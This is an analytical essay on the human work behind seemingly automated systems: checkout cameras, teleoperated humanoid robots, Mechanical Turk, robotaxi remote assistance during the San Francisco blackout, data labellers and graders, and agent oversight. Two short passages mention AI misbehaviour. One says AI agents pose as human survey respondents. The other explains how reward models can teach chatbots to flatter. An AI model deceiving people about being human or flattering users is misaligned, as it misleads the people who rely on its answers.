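In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out technology, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors track who took what, and Amazon sends a receipt afterwards. In May 2023 the news site The Information reported on the people behind the technology. Its reporter Theo Wayt recalled in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India who labelled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both kinds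 of work. Retail Insight Network also quotes Wayt as reporting about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

Few people noticed until April 2024, when Amazon removed the technology from its US grocery shops. A distorted version of the story then spread, in which workers in India watched shoppers live and wrote their receipts. Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue and said that its staff label data but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

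This denial does not rule out people checking a recording before the receipt goes out, and Amazon's Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, confirmed that they sometimes do. He told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that the software estimates a confidence level for each event, and someone may check the events that fall below a threshold. Reviewers also sample cases close to the threshold to find out what lowered the confidence level. He said people check a very small percentage of receipts, but would not give the figure.

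Kumar said the figure of 700 "sounds high". He conceded that his staff had labelled a significant portion of transactions in the early days of the large shops, but said they did so afterwards, to train the software. Wayt's figure is easier to reconcile with Kumar's account than the headlines suggested. One sale might need several reviews, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales need not mean that people reviewed 70 percent of sales. Many of the reviews may also have been for training. Only Amazon has the data to show how many receipts depended on a person.

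Retail Insight Network says Amazon dropped the technology because labelling took too much labour for too little improvement. Kumar gave a different reason, that people doing a big grocery shop want a running total as they go. Amazon still sold the system to outside locations, about 140 by April 2024 and, by its own count, more than 360 by January 2026, when it was closing its own Go and Fresh shops. That expansion would be strange if the software still needed hundreds of reviews per 1,000 sales, but it doesn't show how many the software needs now.

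### Robots with someone at the controls

People can help a robot before or during a demonstration. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* draws on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, which Yifan Xu Miller and Elliott Hauser also wrote about in a 2024 journal article. At one technology conference, a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug and it embraced him. An operator hidden from the audience controlled every movement using a virtual-reality headset. At a robot race, two engineers supported a frame to catch the robot if it fell, while two more steered the robot by keyboard and remote control. A camera operator stayed close to the team but filmed only the robot.

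In the laboratory, a humanoid robot failed for months to pick up a bottle and take off the cap. Engineers guided its movements by hand and arranged the room to suit what it could do. One night it succeeded, shakily, and the demonstration video shows about a second of that success.

The essay concludes that machine autonomy is a performance rather than a real feature. The hug supports this, but the bottle is a different case. If the arm was moving under its own control that night, the robot did open the bottle, and the video misled viewers about how often it could. The engineers' preparation belongs in any count of the human labour involved, but preparing the robot is not the same as opening the bottle.

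Repairs are stronger evidence that the robot wasn't self-sufficient. They often took several days to two weeks and required several people working together. A robot that breaks down this often can work alone only for short periods.

Hiding an operator can also be an honest research method. Researchers use this "Wizard of Oz" method to study how people respond to abilities that robots don't yet have. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) says the method is common but has no standard ethical rules, and that participants must come to understand what the robot can really do.

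Companies are now selling humanoid home robots that come with remote human operators. In October 2025, 1X launched NEO, priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. TBPN Digest (2025) quotes the company as saying that NEO "works autonomously by default", and that customers can book a 1X employee to guide it through an unfamiliar task. But people remotely controlled everything NEO did in a demonstration for a Wall Street Journal reviewer. In a press release, 1X said its software could turn any prompt into a "fully autonomous robot action", even for tasks that were new to NEO.

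In July 2026, 钟's *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* relayed a Wired report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a new video. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot that was on sale but relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

Unlike Presto, where the SEC found concealment, 1X tells buyers about its human operators. They do what the robot cannot, and their sessions also train it. Buyers cannot easily find out how often they will need an operator, though, which matters more at home than at a drive-through. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes doubts about privacy.

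Tesla also had people remotely assist its Optimus humanoids when they mingled with guests at a public event in October 2024. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI. Until deliveries begin, outsiders will know Optimus mainly from what Tesla chooses to show them.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

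In 2005, Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a service named after Kempelen's machine. Companies and researchers posted small tasks that computers did badly, such as tagging photographs or transcribing audio clips, and people did them online, often for a few cents each. Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, the service once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks.

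MTurk's customers knew they were paying people, but some used the work to fill gaps in products that their own users believed were automatic. Workers had little information either. Krista Pawloski, who joined MTurk in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' group Turkopticon, describes the job in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. She says customers used pseudonyms, often paid far below the minimum wage, and could refuse to pay for finished work. When she said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times one day, she had to guess whom she was working for.

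That job and much of the later work involved training software. People who had done tasks in place of software now produced the examples it used to learn them. Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk in 2018 as a tool for labelling AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study that put the share of workers passing their tasks to AI at up to 46 percent. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the service on July 30, 2026, and its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives September 30 as the date of permanent closure.

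O'Connor argued in July, before the permanent closure, that the era of people pretending to be machines was over and that machines had begun pretending to be people. She has good evidence for the second claim. Prolific, a company that sells "real human data" from surveys, has experimented with ways to catch AI agents posing as respondents. One is to track the cursor, which people apparently move more erratically. Another is to ask a question that an agent could probably answer but a person shouldn't be able to. Some researchers now survey language models instead of people, with the models answering as people of various ages and backgrounds.

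The first half of her claim is too strong. It holds for simple tasks on a screen, where language models can now do much of what Mechanical Turk's workers did, but not for the robot NEO, whose operators were still supplying its movements three months after she wrote. Pawloski says Amazon had been pulling back for years while competitors took its market, so the end of Mechanical Turk doesn't show that demand for such labour has collapsed. O'Connor herself reports that training work has moved to factory workers in India with cameras strapped to their heads and to professionals who grade AI's answers. Although these people aren't pretending to be machines, products that look automatic will depend on their work.

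The two eras can also overlap in one product. A company might hire people to check its software, and those people might use another AI to do the checking. The company would then overestimate how much of the work people do, whereas Nate's investors underestimated it.

### What can an outsider conclude?

The amount of human work doesn't determine whether a case is fraud. People did everything in NEO's newspaper demonstration and entered every order in Presto's first version, but 1X, which makes NEO, had said that it used human operators.

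| Case | What the people were for | What the seller said about them |
|---|---|---|
| The chess Turk | Substitute, with no plan to replace him | Nothing, since the trick depended on hiding him |
| Nate | Substitute for AI that did not work reliably | Denied using them except in unusual cases, prosecutors allege |
| Presto's own system | Substitute for software still in development | Denied needing them until late 2023 |
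| Just Walk Out | Training and quality check | Acknowledged them, but not the share of receipts they check |
| The hug and the race | Substitute | Let the audience believe the robot acted alone |
| NEO | Substitute and training | Told buyers they could book an operator |
| Mechanical Turk | Substitute at first, later largely training | Told its customers, who did not always tell theirs |

The Turk was a deliberate deception, and prosecutors accuse Saniger of one. The SEC found Presto's statements false and misleading, but the main provision it applied requires only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

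An ordinary user could not have told from any of these products how much of the work people did. A drive-through customer got the same burger whether software or a worker in Manila entered the order. Presto's executives planned for this, and one wrote in 2022 that the company would replace its supplier's system with its own once the two were comparable in accuracy and speed. The figures on human involvement at Nate, Presto and Just Walk Out all came from inside the companies, through prosecutors, a regulator or a reporter.

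People often can't tell from a video whether a robot is being controlled remotely. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,341 people in six countries each watched 12 videos and judged whether a person was operating the robot. Those who saw no explanatory label were right 52.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They judged 64.7 percent of the remote-controlled robots correctly but only 44.6 percent of the others, which suggests that they suspected an operator almost as often when there was none.

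All of Nakajima's videos came from the institute that employed her, so the result may not hold for other companies' robots. She also mentions that robotics experts had spotted signs of remote control in videos that impressed the public. But most viewers aren't experts, and the makers often don't tell them whether a robot is autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten of the makers' own videos in October. Three stated that the robot was autonomous, one was partly labelled, five gave no information, and the tenth was not checked.

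These cases show that a particular company, at a particular time, either lacked software that could do the job or found people cheaper. They don't establish that the task itself needed a person, and chess is the clearest counterexample, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997 without a hidden human player. The cases are also a poor guide to how common hidden labour is, because prosecutors and reporters have little reason to investigate a product that works as advertised.

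A high rate of human intervention can overstate how much help the software needs. Presto's chief executive, Gee Lefevre, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the company's workers stepped in too often. He said this lowered the AI's measured efficiency and kept it from learning from unusual orders. He was selling the product, so he had a reason to blame the workers rather than the software. Presto could test his claim by letting the software finish a random sample of orders alone and counting the mistakes.

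Kumar gave a different reason for keeping people at Just Walk Out, one that would apply even to good software. He said that a system cannot audit its own output, so someone has to check a sample. That is a sound reason for an independent check, but a second machine could do it unless it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

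## Who does the work when a vehicle has no driver aboard?

Vehicles with nobody aboard have usually had a crew somewhere else, and their owners seldom tried to hide it. Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* describes several of these crews. When the US Air Force flew a Predator drone over Afghanistan, a pilot and a sensor operator controlled it from a base in Nevada while analysts at other sites studied the video. A separate crew near the runway handled take-offs and landings, because the delay on the satellite link made it too risky to land the drone from Nevada. On research ships, pilots in a control room steered the undersea robot Jason through a long cable, and the scientists beside them chose what to look at. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer a rover in real time. Scientists and engineers in California planned its day, sent it the plan and waited for the results.

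Each of these machines kept several people busy. A driverless taxi that did the same would cost more to run than one with a driver, so robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, make commercial sense only if each person looks after many of them.

### What remote assistants may do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles 14 questions about the people who help those vehicles remotely. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

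The industry distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or approval while the vehicle controls its own driving, from remote driving, in which that person controls the vehicle directly. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only remote assistance. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that meets an unusual road closure, for example, can send a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who replies with information or a suggestion. The truck follows the suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

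Google's sister company Waymo described its procedure in its own letter to Markey:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The software checks the answer against current conditions and accepts or rejects it.
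5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sent it.

The exchange typically lasts seconds, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the problem before the agent answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. Agents don't watch any car continuously.

In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 70 as the number Waymo employs, but keeping 70 on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week.) About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the US handles collisions and dealings with the police. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder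 of a fast road at 2 mph, though by February they had done this only in training.

Tesla lets remote operators take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort for a car stuck in a bad position, which would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move it.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
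|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No figure | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | No figure | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

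Markey's office treats these delays as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a safe limit for remote assistance. A car at 25 mph travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to someone steering it from the Philippines but much less to someone giving advice, who needs seconds to understand the scene anyway. Markey's complaint about licences seems stronger, because Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and giving good advice about an American road sign requires knowing American rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local US road rules and recertifies everyone every six months.

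The companies' main defence is that the vehicle stays in control and will reject unsafe advice. This does prevent some mistakes. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the vehicle can reject unsafe advice only if its software recognises the danger. If a car requests help because its software can't interpret a scene, that software is poorly equipped to catch a wrong answer. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's incorrect information.

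### How often do people step in?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo said the figures were trade secrets. May Mobility said its rate was changing quickly and that comparing companies' numbers could mislead people. Aurora said only that the frequency varied.

Motional says about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. Its software has evidently become better at getting around such obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose or fell.

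Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is immaterial because many turn out not to need an answer. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the times a car would have been stuck without help, which would be a good measure of self-sufficiency. California already requires companies to report something close to this. They must report each "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports of these stops. It has also argued that nobody can be sure the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. That may well be true, but experts could review a random sample.

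### How many cars can one assistant serve?

Without the intervention rate, outsiders can still work out what Waymo's staffing would allow. Researchers who study how people work with robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can serve:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends helping it. Fan-out is the number of such machines one person could serve if no two needed help at once. If a car drives alone for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 60 / 0.5, or 120 cars.

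Requests do overlap, so a company also needs to know the load on its whole team:

load = N × r × s / c

Here N is the number of vehicles, r is the number of requests each vehicle makes per hour, s is the length of a session in hours, and c is the number of assistants on duty. At a load of 0.5, assistants are busy half the time on average. As the load approaches 1, waits get longer and longer because some requests happen to arrive close together. Above 1, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, so the queue grows.

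Waymo has 70 agents for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If each agent helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 percent of the fleet can receive help at once. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the share would now be 1.6 percent if Waymo had added no agents since February.

The other two numbers, r and s, are secret, so the table below uses assumed values for both. It shows the average number of assistants who would be busy if all 3,000 cars were on the road.

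| Requests per vehicle-hour | 10-second sessions | 30-second sessions | 60-second sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 67 | 200 | 400 |

If each session lasts 30 seconds, one request per vehicle-hour would keep 25 assistants busy, so a team of 70 would cope easily. Four requests per vehicle-hour would need 100 assistants. A team of 70 could handle at most 2.8 requests per vehicle-hour.

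Suppose the rate did rise to four requests per car per hour, with 30-second sessions. The cars would send 12,000 requests an hour and the team could answer 8,400, so at first the queue would grow by 60 cars a minute. If every car stopped while it waited, the queue would eventually level off, because stopped cars send no new requests. At that point, 2,100 cars would be moving and sending the 8,400 requests an hour that the team can handle. The other 900 would be standing in the road, 70 of them getting help and 830 waiting about six minutes each.

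In ordinary conditions the load is probably far lower. Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, only about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Waymo also says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile.

When remote staff are overloaded, a company can add staff or run fewer cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes either step if necessary. This works if the company notices in time, but it may fail if an event raises the rate of requests from hundreds of cars at once.

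### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Waymo described what its cars did in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), and in a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for a response. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was much smaller. They had caused little trouble in smaller power failures.

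The first lights went out at around noon, and the cars managed well for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and the answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis was actually the number of stops. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on autonomously. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

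A simple calculation shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity on a normal day could run out of it within an hour. If 70 agents were on duty, Waymo had 3,000 cars on the road, and each car outside the blackout made one 30-second request an hour, the cars outside the blackout would have occupied 18 agents and left 52 for San Francisco. Those 52 would have fallen behind once each of the 829 cars there sent a request more often than every eight minutes. With 10-second sessions, the limit would have been about one request every two minutes. Waymo gave no count of the requests, so nobody outside the company can say how close this is to what happened.

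The software kept control of the cars that evening, as the companies had assured people it would, but it kept some of them stationary until a person answered. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an ambulance. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that was on its way to a call when it met a disabled Waymo car, and that arrived 40 minutes late. At the electrical substation where the power failure began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire crews.

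Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city received about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, but most had nothing to do with Waymo, and the city says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

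Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars were following a rule their designers had chosen, and the company kept the rule as its fleet outgrew it. Waymo more or less conceded this when it said afterwards that it was refining the confirmation checks to match its current scale. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need for governments to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

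More assistants might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who takes the next request from a general pool sees only one car and its problem. The load formula also leaves out the order, because it treats each request as a separate job.

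Waymo has since changed the software so that it can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Here software clearly removed a human task without moving it to anyone else. Whether it also removed a useful check depends on how often the assistants had been telling cars to wait. If they nearly always approved the crossing, the check had only caused delay.

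Other changes added human work. Waymo told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, though it would not say how many people it had added. A California law passed in 2024 required robotaxi companies, by July 1, 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Events other than blackouts also caused trouble. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor asked members of Congress to regulate Waymo after its cars caused gridlock on July 4.

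### Cleaners, mechanics and firefighters

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce behind Waymo's cars, as Waymo told Markey. The company also relies on mechanics, cleaners, security guards, electricians who maintain the chargers, and professional drivers who test the technology.

Reist interviewed a contractor who had worked at Waymo's San Francisco depots, in the lowest grade of what the worker called a very hierarchical system. The contractor mainly managed zones of a parking lot but also cleaned up human faeces. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) attributes messes like these partly to the absence of a driver who might deter bad behaviour. If so, removing the driver has created some cleaning work as well as moving existing cleaning work to the depot.

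The depot workers support the claim that autonomy moves human work elsewhere, because taxi drivers often did this cleaning between fares. Reist goes too far in thinking that these workers expose Waymo's claims of autonomy as superficial. Ordinary taxis need cleaning too, and whether a car can drive itself doesn't depend on who cleans it.

Some of the driver's other duties have gone to people whom Waymo doesn't employ. A taxi driver can wake a passenger who falls asleep, but in a robotaxi firefighters may have to do it. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

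First responders also move stranded cars. A Waymo spokesman said that the company's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the San Francisco blackout and that first responders moved two. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders did so, and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agree that the company relies too much on first responders to move its cars. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders, in the US and abroad, to deal with its vehicles, but their time doesn't appear in any count of its staff.

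If about 1,600 Waymo cars are moving at a typical moment, the same service with drivers would need 1,600 people at the wheel, or about 6,700 full-time jobs. The remote assistants account for roughly 300. The bold version of the redistribution claim holds that about as much human work remains as before. For that to be true, Waymo and the public services would need some 6,400 additional full-time workers doing things that an ordinary taxi fleet doesn't need.

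It is much more likely that a large amount of human work has disappeared than that all of it has moved elsewhere. Waymo says that it is creating thousands of jobs, so the second possibility isn't absurd. But many of those jobs are for mechanics and cleaners, whom a conventional fleet would also need, and the construction jobs will end when the depots are finished. Waymo's payroll records, including its contractors' hours, could settle the question.

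### Was Mindell right about cars?

In 2015, Mindell argued that complete automation was not the logical end point for cars. He criticised Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, for pursuing a car without a steering wheel. He thought keeping people involved, as in aircraft and submersibles, would serve drivers better.

For taxis, he was wrong about the driver's seat. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Oh (2026). The forecaster FutureSearch (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage at about 6 million miles a week by late November. Nobody aboard these cars drives them, and nobody steers them remotely in normal service. Unlike the Apollo astronauts, the driver did not become a supervisor with better instruments.

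The safety record also counts against the idea that a car needs a person at the wheel. Waymo reported that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, and remote assistants were on duty throughout, so both the cars and the staff contributed to the record. Even so, the comparison would have to be very wrong for Waymo's record to be worse than that of human drivers.

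But the record is an average, and Waymo's cars have done badly in some conditions. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide.

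Days after California banned robotaxis from freeways, Waymo issued two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations they have no script for.

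These failures fit Mindell's warning that people overlook what surrounds an autonomous machine. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light or a crew closes a lane, the rules of the road change on the spot, and a car that follows the usual rules will do the wrong thing. With the freeway ban, a human regulator narrowed the conditions in which Waymo may claim bounded autonomy.

His claim that automation transforms human involvement without eliminating it has also held up so far. Waymo's assistants resemble the people in his undersea example. But their role is shrinking as the software improves, and his claim would still be true if each assistant looked after 10,000 cars.

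His forecast probably failed for taxis because his examples came from places where removing people saved relatively little. On a deep-sea expedition, the pilot's wages are a small part of the cost, and the scientists want to be involved anyway. Most taxi passengers only want to get home, and the driver's wages make up much of the cost of every ride. Robotaxis also repeat similar trips millions of times, so their developers have far more experience to learn from than a few expeditions a year would provide.

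The forecast has been more accurate for cars that people own. Markey's office reported that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which the company sells to ordinary drivers, still requires constant human supervision. Private owners pay no wages to the person at the wheel, so carmakers have less to gain from removing the driver than taxi companies do.

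## Whose work stands behind today's AI agents?

Waymo can count its remote assistants by checking who is on shift, because they work while the cars drive. But much of the human work behind an AI agent happens before or after it runs, so anyone who watches only the run will miss it. People write and grade training examples months before the agent starts a task, and someone may spend weeks afterwards repairing what it produced.

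A rough sum puts all this work on one scale:

human hours per task = T / N + D + A

T is the total time people spent preparing training material for the model, and N is the number of tasks the model then does. D is the time people spend helping during one task, and A is the time they spend checking and repairing the result. A popular model does so many tasks that T/N is small even when T is very large. D and A don't shrink as N grows, because someone has to spend that time again on every task.

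### Labellers, experts and graders

Labelling means marking up data so that software can learn from it. Before a model can learn to write autopsy reports, people must outline wounds in thousands of crime-scene photographs, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Ephantus Kanyugi, a labeller in Kenya, said nobody offered mental health support for this work. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labelling platforms from home in Colombia, earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed such workers from 30 countries, found most of them live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

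Pay rises steeply with expertise. As models improved, companies needed people who could judge answers in fields such as chemistry or law. In 2025, Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, was offering experts $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported rates of $150 an hour or more. Brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit programmers, lawyers and investment bankers at these rates to train models for companies like OpenAI and Meta. Even these workers are easy to replace and have little job security.

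Americans do low-paid data work too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would cut the real rate to less than $12 an hour. The sample is small, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

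Other people grade the finished product. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, but personal details sometimes get through OpenAI's filter. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

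This is a lot of work in total but very little per user. If 900 contractors each worked 2,000 hours a year, their work would come to about seven seconds a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. OpenAI buys much more training work than this, but even a total a hundred times larger would come to only 12 minutes a year per user. Bad working conditions like Kanyugi's still matter, however thinly the work is spread. But hidden training work supports only the modest version of the redistribution claim and lends little support to the bold version, that about as much human work remains as before.

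### How a judgement gets into a model

The seven seconds go a long way because of how training works. In the simplest method, an expert writes a good answer and the model learns to imitate it. A rating takes a longer route. Suppose a contractor prefers reply A to reply B. Engineers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts them:

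probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. If A scores two points higher, it gives about 88 percent. The chatbot then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. No person reads most of these replies. Instead, the software applies a formula based on the contractors' choices, and it does so millions of times.

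Random mistakes by individual raters largely cancel out over many ratings, but shared mistakes do not. If most raters like flattery, they score it highly and the chatbot learns to flatter. Poor working conditions can also produce shared mistakes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 87 percent of their respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

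Experts also write tasks for agents, along with a way to mark the results. A programmer might describe a bug and supply a test that passes only when the bug is gone. The agent can then attempt the task thousands of times, and the test marks each attempt. Casilli told AFP, in a report republished by Dawn, that new models will need human-verified data "for as long as it's based on automated learning". He may be right about tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, but when software can mark the answer, people only need to write the problem and the test, not check each attempt.

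### Approvals and interruptions

The best data on human work during a run come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it studied. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also samples 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, by agents that outside customers had built on Claude. These calls covered a much wider range of uses, but the researchers could not link them into sessions. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than a person read and classified the records.

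| In Claude Code | Earlier, or among new users | Later, or among experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (one in a thousand lasts longer) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Sessions in which Claude may take every action without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's staff only | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

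A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, but the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rush of new users and the end of the holidays, when people went back from hobby projects to work, may explain this.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That would be under-reliance, like NASA's close direction of the Mars rovers. The inference is plausible but weakly supported, since turns also get longer when people set bigger tasks.

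Experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often than new users. By default, Claude Code requires approval before each action, so a new user can stop a mistake by refusing approval. Experienced users tend to let the agent run and interrupt when they dislike what they see. This takes far fewer human decisions. At about ten actions per turn, the average Anthropic later reported, a user who approves everything by hand makes about ten decisions a turn, whereas experienced users interrupt about one turn in eleven.

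Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges in the study that experienced users might also be attempting harder tasks. For the ten in eleven turns that users didn't interrupt, the records don't show whether they were watching closely or were away.

The fall in interventions among Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that some human work has disappeared, because Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. But the fall is measured per session. If the staff ran 64 percent more sessions in December than in August, their total number of interventions stayed the same, as the law of stretched systems would predict.

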